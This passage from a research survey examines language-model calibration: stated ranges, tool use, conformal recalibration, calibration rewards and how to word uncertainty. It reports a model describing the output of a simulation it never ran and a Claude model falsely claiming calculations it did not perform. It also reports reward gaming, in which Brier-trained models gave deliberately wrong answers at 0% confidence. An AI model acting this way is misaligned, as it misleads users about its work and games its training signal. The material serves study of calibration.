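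Without a Python tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro set the problem up correctly and identified the need for a simulation, but sometimes reported the output of a simulation it had never run, much as a Claude model claimed to have calculated a cosine. With Python, it wrote a working simulation, and its probabilities were close to those from the researchers' simulation. A reader who saw only the two final answers might have trusted them equally.

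The researchers supplied the distributions, so their experiment shows that a model can carry uncertainty through a calculation, but not that it can choose sensible ranges for inputs it has to guess. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a training environment for forecasting agents, tells them to skip the code if they would have to invent the numbers, since "a guess run through a simulation is still a guess". That advice is too strict for Fermi problems, because a simulation can prevent the mistake of giving the final figure the same range as a single input, even though it doesn't improve the guesses.

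Code can run without errors and still use a poorly chosen distribution. Suppose the program draws each input in the shower example uniformly between half the guess and twice the guess. The range above the guess is twice as long as the range below it, so two thirds of the draws for each input exceed the guess, and the median simulated total is about 6 million litres instead of 3.2 million.

*Calibration, Not Compilation* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models make such mistakes. The researchers asked nine models to write 45 statistical programs each from neutral descriptions. Among the programs that ran, between 15% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 47% (GPT-4o-mini) used a statistical model that did not fit the data, for example by assuming that extreme values were rarer than they were. Ordinary software tests, which check that a program runs and returns numbers of the right shape,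 caught none of these errors.

Telling models that a program had passed all its tests also made them less likely to fix it. In a repair experiment with programs that were wrong in ways the code alone did not reveal, models fixed 36% when told only that the program might be wrong, 27% when told that all tests had passed, and 46% when told how the program's predictions differed from the data. A Fermi estimate has no data for such a comparison. Checking only whether a program was consistent with its own assumptions detected 5% of the errors, which was no higher than the false alarm rate.

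### Confidence in wrong answers

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, compared how search and code affect the confidence of one small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct (3 billion parameters). They ran it without tools, with a prompt explaining how to use a tool, and after reinforcement learning with the tool. For search, they used factual questions from NQ and HotpotQA and a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. For code, they used competition mathematics. The table gives accuracy on all questions and average confidence on the questions that all three versions got wrong.

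| Questions | Tool | Accuracy: no tool | Accuracy: prompted | Accuracy: trained | Confidence: no tool | Confidence: prompted | Confidence: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | Search | 15.5% | 34.3% | 43.1% | 87.9% | 90.1% | 94.8% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 18.7% | 22.4% | 27.4% | 85.9% | 91.1% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 12.2% | 4.4% | 18.2% | 96.8% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 15.7% | 5.8% | 19.8% | 96.8% | 90.4% | 87.9% |
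| MATH-500 | Code | 63.4% | 48.6% | 77.0% | 97.1% | 91.3% | 89.0% |

Confidence in wrong answers rose with search and fell with code on every set of questions. Training alone can't explain the contrast, since it also appeared when the researchers changed only the prompt. Even the lowest confidence figure, 85.9%, is very high for answers that were all wrong.

Calibration depends on accuracy as well as confidence in wrong answers. On MATH-500, prompting the model to use code lowered confidence in wrong answers by 6 percentage points but lowered accuracy by 15. If confidence changed by a similar amount on the other questions, the model became more overconfident overall. On NQ, training with search raised confidence in wrong answers by 7 points but raised accuracy by 28, so overall overconfidence probably fell.

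In a further test that supports this reading, the search-trained model answered 34.8% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified correctly with the old copy of Wikipedia and had an ECE of 0.610. With live web search, its accuracy rose to 76.2% and its ECE fell to about 0.21. Calibration improved even though live results are noisier than Wikipedia, so noise alone does not determine how well a searching model is calibrated, and finding the answer more often mattered more in this test.

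Xuan and colleagues suggest that code lowers confidence because a faulty program often produces an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns something, and the model may mistake finding pages for finding the answer. If so, code may lower confidence less when the model is estimating a number, because a program that multiplies four guesses will almost never crash. Experiments by Xu and colleagues suggest that a run without errors can be falsely reassuring.

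The code-trained model was still badly calibrated on hard problems. Its ECE was about 0.69 on both AIME sets, compared with 0.151 on MATH-500, and on AIME 2024 its AUROC of 0.489 was no better than chance. Xuan and colleagues tested no model above 7 billion parameters, so either tool could affect a frontier model quite differently.

### Hard search questions

BrowseComp, which OpenAI published in 2025, is the best-known test of browsing agents. Its questions have short answers that are hard to find but easy to check. According to Xuan and colleagues, models with browsing had higher calibration errors than models without it on both BrowseComp and a Chinese counterpart.

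These benchmarks select questions on which search does badly. For the Chinese version, *BrowseComp-ZH* (Zhou, Leon and colleagues, 2025), writers revised any question whose answer appeared on the first page of results from Baidu, Bing or Google, and made a question harder if GPT-4o and DeepSeek could both answer it easily with search. On the final 289 questions, DeepSeek-R1 was right 23.2% of the time without web access and 7.6% with it. Some of that drop may come from the selection, which removed questions that DeepSeek's search handled well.

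Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *LoHoSearch* that the best models now answer over 90% of BrowseComp questions correctly. Their own benchmark has 544 harder questions, which they built from links between obscure Wikipedia pages. *K-BrowseComp* (2026) has 300 questions about Korea. The table shows some results from both.

| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
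| LoHoSearch | GPT-5.5 | 34.7% | 48% |
| LoHoSearch | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 16.0% | 35% |
| LoHoSearch | Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.6% | 31% |
| LoHoSearch | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.3% | 72% |
| K-BrowseComp | GPT-5.5 | 45.7% | 32% |
| K-BrowseComp | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 30.0% | 18% |

GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both had lower accuracy and higher calibration error on LoHoSearch, which is consistent with the hard-easy effect. Difficulty doesn't fully explain the calibration errors, though, because Claude and Gemini had similar accuracy but very different calibration errors. Some models also left out the confidence rating on LoHoSearch, which makes its figures less precise. The results show that models with search can be very overconfident, but they don't show whether search caused this, because neither benchmark tested the models without it.

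When models search the web, their confidence can help a user choose between answers even if it is too high. In *BrowseConf* (2025), no model was right more than 53.3% of the time when it stated 90–94% confidence on BrowseComp. But answers with less than 70% confidence were almost never right, and those with more than 95% were right over twice as often as average. Zhao and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash attempt each LoHoSearch question 16 times. A single attempt was right about 9% of the time. Choosing the attempt with the highest confidence raised accuracy to 24.6%, more than either of the voting methods they tried.

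### Forecasts of quantities

The questions in BrowseComp and its successors have names, dates and other short answers, so they provide little evidence about ranges. Qin and Andriushchenko tested ranges in *QuantSightBench*, with 1,000 questions about quantities in the news. One question is about the shortfall in the world's silver supply in 2025, which turned out to be 117.6 million ounces. Models gave 90% intervals under three conditions: with the question alone, with a little background text, or with a tool for searching about 320,000 news articles. The articles dated from January to August 2025, and the answers came from reports between September 2025 and January 2026.

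With search, none of the 11 models reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest, at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4%. GLM-4.7 covered 62.7% and DeepSeek v3.2 covered 61.5%. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same developer.

Background text, a single sentence in the published examples, generally improved both coverage and interval scores, and search improved them further. The gains from search were largest for open models such as GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2, and smaller for the leading commercial models. GPT-5.1 may not have gained any coverage from search, since it covered 74.6% of outcomes with search and between 76.0% and 78.4% with background text. The search prompt also included an instruction to give wide intervals if the model found nothing relevant, which may account for some of the improvement in other models.

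Some questions were not true forecasts. One asked how many deaths from the June 2025 Air India crash officials had confirmed by that October, a figure an agent could probably find in the archive. Such questions may partly explain why coverage was about 86% when the agent searched for one round and 65% when it searched for five. Agents keep searching when an answer is hard to find, so the lower coverage does not show that extra searches harmed calibration.

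Coverage also fell as quantities grew. Most models covered more than 80% of true values between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000, and several covered less than half. Still, every model tended to give relatively wider intervals when its estimates were further off, so the width of an interval gave some information about accuracy.

More reasoning had mixed effects on coverage in the tests with background text.

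| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | not tested | 65.0% |

Only Opus improved much. With 1,000 questions, each figure has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so the differences for GPT-5.1 could be due to chance.

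Qin and Andriushchenko also asked three models for 80%, 90% and 95% intervals. Unlike GPT-4o-mini on Fermi problems, these models gave wider intervals at higher levels, but their coverage fell further below the requested level as that level rose. If errors followed a bell curve and every interval were too narrow by the same factor, the shortfall would shrink. For example, a model with 75% coverage at the 90% level would fall short by 17 points at the 80% level and 12 at the 95% level. The growing shortfall suggests that the models widened their intervals too little, or that some of their errors were far larger than a bell curve allows.

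Leaving the confidence level out of the prompt reduced coverage with web search from 75.3% to 68.2% for GPT-5.4 and from 73.6% to 67.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. This isn't overconfidence in the strict sense, because a range without a stated level has no target coverage to fall short of. But someone who asks for "a range" will get a narrower one than someone who asks for a 90% interval, and won't know how likely it is to contain the answer.

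### When search makes an estimate worse

Hobor and colleagues got a less favourable result in a small trial of web search on their population statistics. They let models run up to five searches per question at low reasoning effort, on 25 questions from each of their four datasets, and compared the estimates with those the same models had given without search. Across the four models they report, search produced the better estimate in only 39.8% of comparisons, a significant decline (*p* = 0.009).

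With web search, the median absolute error rose by 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 77% for Gemini 3 Pro, while Gemini 3 Flash showed no significant change. GPT-5.2's median error fell from 5.5 to 2.6, but this could be chance because there were only 32 matched questions. Hobor and colleagues suggest that search disrupts models that already have good internal knowledge. This explanation fits Gemini 3 Pro, whose median error without search was about 16% of the true value. It fits Claude Sonnet 4.5 less well, because its median error across the full set of questions was 80%, higher than GPT-5.2's 71%.

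The kind of question may matter more. Hobor and colleagues computed their statistics from raw data and chose ones that no source states outright, so a search will often return a figure for something similar. One question is what share of Americans have smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their lives. A page about smoking is more likely to give the share who smoke now, which is much lower. Search won 47% of comparisons on national health statistics, which are relatively easy to find online, and only 25% on the American health survey. This difference fits the explanation, although search did not help on average even with the national statistics.

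This trial measured the accuracy of estimates rather than the coverage of intervals, so it does not contradict *QuantSightBench*. A model can give a worse estimate with a range that is more likely to contain the true value. The news archive also held articles on the same subjects as the questions. In *TimeSeek* (2026), a test of forecasting agents, search helped on economics and sport but often made no difference or did harm on politics and science. Search seems to help when public sources report the quantity or something that closely determines it.

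A model can become overconfident in a derived figure if it treats a near match as exact. Suppose it looks up the town's population and shower flow, and narrows its range to a factor of 2.7. If the population it found is for the whole metropolitan area and is twice the town's, the range covers the truth only about 68% of the time. The original guess, with a range of a factor of 4, would have covered it 90% of the time. To avoid this, the model has to judge both how reliable the source is and how well it fits the question. *DualStake* (2026) trains research agents to rate their confidence in their evidence and in their answer separately, which could make such a mismatch easier to see.

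## Correcting overconfident intervals by recalibration and by training

A user who suspects that a model's ranges are too narrow can widen them by an amount learned from questions with known answers. A developer can instead train the model to state confidence that better matches its accuracy. Widening works on any model, but it doesn't identify which answers need it most. Training might teach a model to identify them, although most experiments have trained models to state the probability that an answer is right rather than to adjust the width of a range.

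### Conformal recalibration

Conformal recalibration starts from a set of calibration questions whose true values the analyst knows. In the version that Epstein and colleagues applied to FermiEval, each question gets a score for how far the true value *y* lies outside the model's interval from *L* to *U*:

$$s = \max(L - y,\; y - U)$$

The score is positive for a miss and negative if the truth lies well inside the interval. The analyst sorts the *n* scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at rank

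$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. That score is the widening *q*, and every new interval runs from *L* − *q* to *U* + *q*. If *q* is negative, the intervals shrink, so the method also corrects a model that is too cautious.

With 19 calibration questions and a 90% target, the rank is 0.9 × 20 = 18. Suppose 11 of the 19 intervals contain the truth and the other eight miss by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.1, 1.6 and 3.0 orders of magnitude. The 18th smallest score is 1.6. Extending both ends by 1.6 orders of magnitude turns an interval of 100,000 to 1 million (5 to 6 in log10) into one of about 2,500 to 40 million (3.4 to 7.6).

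The rule works because the score of a new question from the same pool as the 19 is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has an 18 in 20 chance of being no larger than the 18th smallest calibration score, in which case the widened interval contains the true value. This holds whatever the shape of the errors or the quality of the model.

However, the 90% is an average over the calibration sets that the analyst might have drawn. With 19 questions, about one set in 20 produces intervals that cover less than 77% of new answers. With 500 questions, coverage will usually be within 3 points of 90%. Higher targets need more data, and a 99% target requires at least 99 calibration questions, because with fewer the formula gives a rank larger than the number of questions.

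### Results on Fermi problems and population statistics

Epstein and colleagues recalibrated three models and tested them on 500 new questions. Coverage came close to the nominal level for all three, and the interval scores fell at every level.

| Model | 90%: before | 90%: after | 95%: before | 95%: after | 99%: before | 99%: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 31.0 | 21.6 | 63.7 | 43.6 | 321.9 | 122.2 |
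| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9 | 20.8 | 55.6 | 42.7 | 237.6 | 109.0 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 28.9 | 23.3 | 59.3 | 42.6 | 318.6 | 125.3 |

The paper's abstract gives the improvement at the 99% level as a 54% fall in the interval score, but the average fall across the three models in the table is 59.4%. The 54% figure matches the fall for GPT-4o-mini alone.

Recalibrated intervals can have the right coverage and still be too wide to be useful. GPT-4o-mini's average score at the 99% level was 109 even after recalibration, so its intervals were probably much wider than ten orders of magnitude on average. If they had averaged ten orders and 1% of them had missed, those would have had to miss by about 50 orders of magnitude on average to produce that score.

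The 99% level is also very sensitive to errors in the answer key. With 500 calibration questions the rank is 496, so the fifth-largest miss sets the widening for all the other questions. Five badly wrong entries in the key would determine that widening.

Hobor and colleagues adapted the method because their questions mix percentages with salaries, and adding the same amount to both would make no sense. They divided the error of each estimate by the full width of the model's interval. If a model answers 20% ± 2 and the truth is 25%, the score is 5/4 = 1.25. If 1.25 is the score at the required rank, 20% ± 2 becomes 20% ± 5, and 20% ± 4 becomes 20% ± 10.

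Hobor and colleagues fitted this correction separately for each combination of model, reasoning effort and dataset, using 30% of the answers. Coverage rose from 9–44% to nearly 95% for most combinations. But each dataset has only 100 questions, so each combination has at most 30 calibration answers. With 30 answers, the formula for 95% coverage uses the 30th-ranked answer, which is the worst one, to set the widening for the whole group. They flagged groups with fewer than 15 calibration answers as too small, though the formula needs at least 19 at this level.

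Both versions preserve the order of the widths, so they don't make the widths a better guide to which estimates are wrong.

### Mixing recalled and estimated numbers

The guarantee holds on average over questions like those in the calibration set, but not necessarily for each kind of question. Suppose a model answers equal numbers of recall and estimation questions and gives both the same interval width. Its errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for recalled numbers and 1 for estimated ones. The table shows the factor by which a 90% interval then extends above and below the model's answer.

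| Calibration set | Recalled: range | Recalled: coverage | Estimated: range | Estimated: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds together | 19 | 100% | 19 | 80% |
| Each kind separately | 1.5 | 90% | 44 | 90% |

Coverage over the whole mixture is exactly 90%, but the range for a mountain's height is far too wide, and a "90%" range for an estimate contains the true value only 80% of the time. If nine tenths of the questions in use ask for estimates, overall coverage drops to 82%, because the calibration set no longer resembles the questions.

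Calibrating each kind separately solves this if the analyst can sort the questions. An outside observer can't tell whether a model recalled a number or derived it, but the sorting doesn't have to be perfect, because the guarantee holds within any group the analyst can define without looking at the true value. The analyst could sort questions by whether a reference work is likely to print the figure and by how many inputs the model has to guess. Each group then needs its own calibration questions. The separate fits of Hobor and colleagues don't test this idea, because they divided questions by subject and used almost only statistics that no source states outright.

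For calculated numbers, the analyst should use the calibration questions to estimate how often similar results are right, not how far to widen a range. If 82% are right and the errors can be any size, a 90% interval has to be wide enough to include the true value for 8 of the 18 wrong results in every hundred, and the correct results get the same width without needing it.

### Using more of the model's own uncertainty

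Epstein and colleagues also looked for a way to get better intervals without known answers. They told GPT-4o-mini to reply with only the exponent, as a whole number, and recorded the probabilities of the 20 most likely first tokens. Starting with the most probable exponent, they added others until the total probability exceeded the nominal level. The interval runs from the smallest exponent in that set to the largest.

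Suppose the model's probabilities are 60% for 5, 20% for 6, 8% for 4, 7% for 9 and 5% for 7. The first three add up to 88%, so a 90% set must also include 9. The interval then runs from 4 to 9, although the model gave 8 no probability.

| Nominal level | Coverage: stated interval | Coverage: token probabilities | Score: stated interval | Score: token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 |
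| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 |

Coverage improved at every level, but at 90% the added width worsened the score more than the reduction in misses improved it. Conformal recalibration scored better throughout. Coverage also reached only 90% when the target was 99%, so the token probabilities were overconfident too, though much less than the stated intervals. Flattening the probabilities would widen the sets further, but choosing how much to flatten them also requires questions with known answers.

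The method requires token probabilities, which the other two developers' interfaces did not provide in enough detail. The model must also answer without writing out its reasoning, because once it has reasoned its way to a number, it usually assigns that number nearly all the probability.

A second proposal, which follows from the perception-tunnel hypothesis, is to combine repeated intervals by taking the 5th percentile of the lower bounds and the 95th percentile of the upper bounds. The rule works because the size of the slice, β, cancels out. A slice starts at a random point between 0 and 1 − β, and the model puts its lower bound 0.05β above that point. The 5th percentile of the starting points is 0.05(1 − β), so the combined lower bound is 0.05(1 − β) + 0.05β = 0.05. With β = 0.65, 50 queries would typically put this bound within about one percentile point of the 5th percentile. On Fermi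 problems, however, no way of combining intervals can remove the error that a model repeats in every answer.

### Shifting the estimate

Recalibration can also change the estimate itself. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič fitted a straight line that predicts the logarithm of the true value from the average logarithm of a model's answers. They fitted it on nine tenths of the Fermi problems and applied it to the remaining tenth. The error of a single answer fell by a median of 2.7% across 15 models, and by at most 11.8%.

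The line removed each model's overall bias, but the variance of the error specific to each question barely changed (a median increase of 0.5%). A correction that uses only the estimate could not have done more. If a model answers "10 million" to two questions whose true values are 1 billion and 100,000, the line moves both answers to the same value.

That remaining error limits how narrow a calibrated range can be when the correction is the same for every question. Its standard deviation was about 2.6 orders of magnitude for these small models. If the error followed a normal distribution, a 90% range of fixed width would have to extend 4.3 orders of magnitude in each direction, a factor of about 20,000. A narrower range is possible only if the model, or something that reads its answers, can distinguish the quantities the model estimates well from those it doesn't.

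### Why a Brier reward favours honest confidence

Reinforcement learning can reward a model for making that distinction. Suppose an answer has a probability *p* of being right and the model states confidence *q*. Its expected Brier penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term does not depend on *q*, so the model loses least by stating *q* = *p*.

But the model also chooses its answer, and p(1 − p) is zero for an answer that is certain to be wrong. A model can therefore avoid any penalty by writing nonsense with 0% confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, saw this happen: when they trained a model on the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell to zero. Their solution is to add a point for a correct answer. With *c* = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

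$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

A model that states its true probability of being right, *p*, then has an expected score of *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². This rises with *p*, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's true probability.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on a version of HotpotQA that sometimes leaves out the paragraphs needed for the answer. On questions from the standard version, ECE was 0.03, compared with 0.37 when training rewarded only correctness, and accuracy was almost the same (62.1%, compared with 63.0%). After training on mathematics, ECE on mathematical problems was 0.10, compared with 0.26 when only correctness was rewarded. Their prompt also told the model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a confidence, but this helped much less than the reward did. On HotpotQA, the analysis alone lowered ECE from 0.37 to 0.34, while the reward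 without the analysis lowered it to 0.09.

### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

Small changes to this reward can make a deliberately wrong answer score higher than an honest attempt. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out which rewards have this flaw. If the Brier penalty counts double, an honest model's expected reward is *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative when *p* is below 50%. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores zero, which is higher. With a logarithmic penalty in place of the Brier score, the deliberate error scores higher whenever *p* is below about 65%.

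They trained Qwen2.5-3B with each reward on HotpotQA questions that sometimes lacked the necessary text. The table gives accuracy.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and double Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithmic | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The relative loss was greatest on hard questions, where giving up could raise the model's reward most. The two faulty rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero on one set of mathematical problems and made little difference on another. Damani and colleagues also tried a logarithmic reward on HotpotQA and saw only a small drop in accuracy, so the incentive doesn't always take effect. When it does, anyone measuring only ECE would mistake the damage for an improvement.

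Xuan and colleagues found a large loss of accuracy even with Damani and colleagues' reward. When they used it to train Qwen2.5-3B as a search agent, the model answered 22.3% of NQ questions correctly, compared with 43.1% when they rewarded only correctness. In theory, Damani and colleagues' reward never favours a wrong answer, but it gives the model little incentive to attempt hard questions. Raising the chance of success from 0 to 20% adds 0.04 to the expected reward, compared with 0.20 under a correctness-only reward.

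Their alternative separates right answers from wrong ones:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta_1\bigl[1-(1-q)^2\bigr] & \text{if right} \\ -\beta_2\,q^2 & \text{if wrong} \end{cases}$$

Under the new reward, a right answer earns at least 1 and a wrong answer at most 0, whatever the confidence. Under the earlier reward, from Damani and colleagues, both earn 0 when the model states 0% confidence. The new reward gave 45.5% accuracy on NQ and an ECE of 0.303, compared with an ECE of 0.528 for the correctness reward. The earlier reward had given a much lower ECE of 0.091, but with half as many correct answers.

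The separated reward favours honesty only if its two weights are equal. The best confidence to state is

$$q = \frac{\beta_1\,p}{\beta_1\,p + \beta_2\,(1-p)}$$

If β₂ is twice β₁, a model with a 50% chance of being right maximizes its expected reward by stating 33% confidence. If the weights are equal, the reward is Damani and colleagues' reward with a smaller Brier term, multiplied by a constant, and the separation comes entirely from giving correctness more weight. This fits another result from Xuan and colleagues, in which cutting the Brier term to a third of its weight gave 44.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.307, nearly the same as with their new reward.

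They also trained a model that solves math problems with code. ECE on MATH-500 fell from 0.151 to 0.057. On the much harder AIME problems, it fell from about 0.69 to 0.57 for 2024 and 0.52 for 2025, so the model was still badly overconfident on these problems, which it usually got wrong.

### Training confidence before and after reasoning

*CALIBER* trains a model to state its confidence twice, before and after reasoning, with a different target each time. If a model solves a problem in 6 of 16 attempts, the target for its confidence before reasoning is 6/16, or 37.5%, in every attempt. The target for its confidence after reasoning is 100% in the six successful attempts and 0% in the other ten. The reward adds a point for a correct answer and subtracts the squared distance between each stated confidence and its target.

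The success rate would be the wrong target after reasoning, because a model that noticed an error in its work would still get the highest reward by reporting 37.5%. Before reasoning, using individual outcomes as the target would lead to the same best answer on average as using the success rate, but with more noise.

The researchers trained two Cohere models on mathematical problems with numerical answers and tested them on other kinds of questions. The table compares the ECE of the rating after reasoning with the ECE from training for correctness only and from their version of the Damani reward.

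| Test | 7B: correctness | 7B: Damani | 7B: *CALIBER* | 30B: correctness | 30B: Damani | 30B: *CALIBER* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.211 | 0.092 | 0.028 | 0.162 | 0.029 | 0.022 |
| GPQA | 0.609 | 0.149 | 0.093 | 0.400 | 0.130 | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA | 0.317 | 0.161 | 0.082 | 0.418 | 0.144 | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA | 0.789 | 0.546 | 0.296 | 0.942 | 0.437 | 0.399 |

The mathematics results make every method look slightly better than it is, because the researchers used the same test problems to choose which stage of training to report. The other three rows don't have this problem. When the researchers swapped the two targets, ECE on mathematics stayed about the same for the smaller model (0.024), but it rose on the other three tests for both models. On TriviaQA, it rose from 0.111 to 0.256 for the larger model.

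The reasoning affects the rating, but not strongly. On the unfamiliar tests, the smaller model raised its confidence by 5 points on average when its answer was right and lowered it by 3.6 points when the answer was wrong.

### Whether the gains transfer to derived figures

*CALIBER* shows that training on calculation can improve calibration on recalled facts. Damani and colleagues also tested the opposite direction. The table gives the ECE of Qwen2.5-7B after training on HotpotQA or on mathematics, with and without the calibration reward.

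| Test | HotpotQA: correctness | HotpotQA: calibration | Mathematics: correctness | Mathematics: calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| SimpleQA | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| MATH-500 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| GSM8K | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

Calibration training on factual questions improved calibration on MATH-500. On GSM8K, it left ECE unchanged but made the model's confidence better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. The model trained for correctness gave almost every answer full confidence, and its AUROC was 0.50. After calibration training, AUROC was 0.74 and accuracy was 86%. A model that is right 86% of the time can't have an ECE of 0.20 through overconfidence alone, so it must have been underconfident on many of these easy problems. Its general level of confidence was too low for the new questions, which recalibration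 can easily correct.

An external classifier transferred less well. Damani and colleagues trained one on HotpotQA to predict whether the correctness-trained model's answers were right. Its ECE was 0.06 on SimpleQA, where 12% of answers were right, and 0.63 on GSM8K, where 80% were. It had evidently learned to give low confidence to unfamiliar questions, which produces a low ECE only when most answers are wrong.

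These results support some transfer between recalled and calculated numbers in models of up to 30 billion parameters. They don't extend to estimated numbers, because every test marks answers only as right or wrong.

### Training on scores for quantities

Some researchers have trained models with scores that penalize a forecast more the further it is from the truth. *GPU Forecasters* (2026) trains gpt-oss-20b to predict how much faster a program will run on a graphics chip, as probabilities over eight ordered bins. One of its rewards uses the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the forecast's cumulative probabilities with the outcome at each boundary between bins. If the model puts all its probability on bin 4, the penalty is 1/7 when the truth is bin 5 and 4/7 when it is bin 8. The Brier score would be the same for both misses. *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive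 Distributions for LLM Regression* (2026) also uses reinforcement learning to train models to predict numbers as distributions.

The choice among proper scoring rules may not matter much. In *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* (2026), a model trained directly on CRPS scored about 1.5% worse on CRPS than one trained in the usual way to predict each digit. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), logarithmic, Brier and other proper rewards all lowered ECE and the Brier score on 965 forecasting questions. The logarithmic reward gave the lowest ECE and the Brier reward the best AUROC. Each question specified the event whose probability the model had to forecast, so the model couldn't improve its score by changing what it forecast.

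The interval score has the same advantage. When a model rates an answer it chose, it can earn reward by deliberately choosing one that is sure to be wrong. With an interval, the true value is fixed, and the model can improve its expected score only by learning more about the quantity or by being more honest about what it doesn't know. Extreme misses would be a practical difficulty, because at the 90% level one miss of 50 orders of magnitude adds a penalty of 1,000 points and could outweigh everything else in a round of training. Capping the penalty would prevent that but would also weaken the incentive to allow for large errors.

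No published study seems to have trained a model on the interval score for quantities it must estimate from memory. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, call for comparing training on proper scores with correcting a model from outside, using the same model, data and computing budget. For Fermi problems, the correction would be conformal recalibration. Training would be worth the extra effort if, at equal coverage, the trained model gave narrow ranges for quantities it estimated accurately and wide ones for the rest.

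## How to word the uncertainty of a derived figure

Most people read an answer without seeing the work behind it, so a well-calibrated range helps them only if the model states it clearly. A hedge is any wording that signals doubt, such as "about", "I think" or a range. Hedging is appropriate when its strength and detail match the evidence for the number. A model can state a well-known recalled number without a hedge, but it should give an estimate as a range and explain the reasons for that range.

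### Matching the wording to the evidence

| Number | Main risk | Appropriate wording |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled and widely published | Very little | The number alone |
| Recalled but rarely published | The model may have invented it | A source the reader can open, or "I don't know" |
| Recalled but changing over time | It may be out of date | The number and its date |
| Calculated from given inputs | A slip of any size | The exact result and how to check it |
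| Estimated | Wrong inputs or a wrong formula | A rounded value, a range and the inputs |

Showing the calculation behind a derived number is more useful than hedging the number with a range, because the reader can repeat the calculation.

The wording should also describe the evidence rather than the model's mental process. A reader can check a statement like "the population is from the latest census" without trusting the model's account of itself. "I worked this out step by step" is as unreliable as Claude's claim to have carried the 1 when adding.

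### One estimate written three ways

The model can estimate the town's shower water again, this time using a census population of 48,700. It guesses 0.8 showers per person a day (good to within a factor of 1.25), 8 minutes per shower (a factor of 2) and 10 litres a minute (a factor of 1.5). The product is 3,116,800 litres a day. If the errors are independent, the rule for combining them gives a 90% range of a factor of 2.3 either way.

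The first version has false precision:

> The town uses 3,116,800 litres of water a day for showers.

The figure looks like a meter reading with an error of at most 50 litres, but the top of its 90% range is five times the bottom. The answer also doesn't mention shower length, so a reader who knows that local showers are short can't use that knowledge.

The second adds a blanket disclaimer:

> The town uses approximately 3,116,800 litres of water a day for showers. This is an estimate and actual figures may vary.

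The disclaimer is true whether the figure is accurate to within 1% or wrong by a factor of 100, so no measurement could contradict it.

The third gives the reader something to work with:

> Showers use about 3 million litres a day, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 1.4 and 7 million. The population (48,700) is from the census. The other inputs are assumptions: 0.8 showers per person a day, 8 minutes per shower, and 10 litres a minute. The length of a shower affects the total most. At 5 minutes, the total would be about 2 million litres.

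A reader can look up the population, replace any assumption and redo the multiplication. The last two sentences also show where more work would help. Finding the true length of a shower would narrow the range from a factor of 2.3 to 1.6, but finding the true flow would narrow it only to 2.1.

The range also matters for decisions. A tank built to hold a day's shower water and sized to the single estimate has about an even chance of being too small. If the range is calibrated, a tank of 7 million litres has about a 1 in 20 chance of being too small.

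Models' stated ranges are often far too narrow, so a written "90%" can be as misleading as surplus digits. But people can test a stated level, unlike a caveat such as "actual figures may vary". Anyone who collects a hundred such answers and later learns the true values can count how many fall outside their ranges and recalibrate.

### Whether a model's words match its own uncertainty

A model can hedge well only if its wording changes with how sure it is. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) call a response faithful if it sounds as certain as the model is. A model that is equally likely to give two contradictory answers shouldn't state either of them flatly. They tested various models on factual questions and found that the wording reflected this kind of uncertainty poorly.

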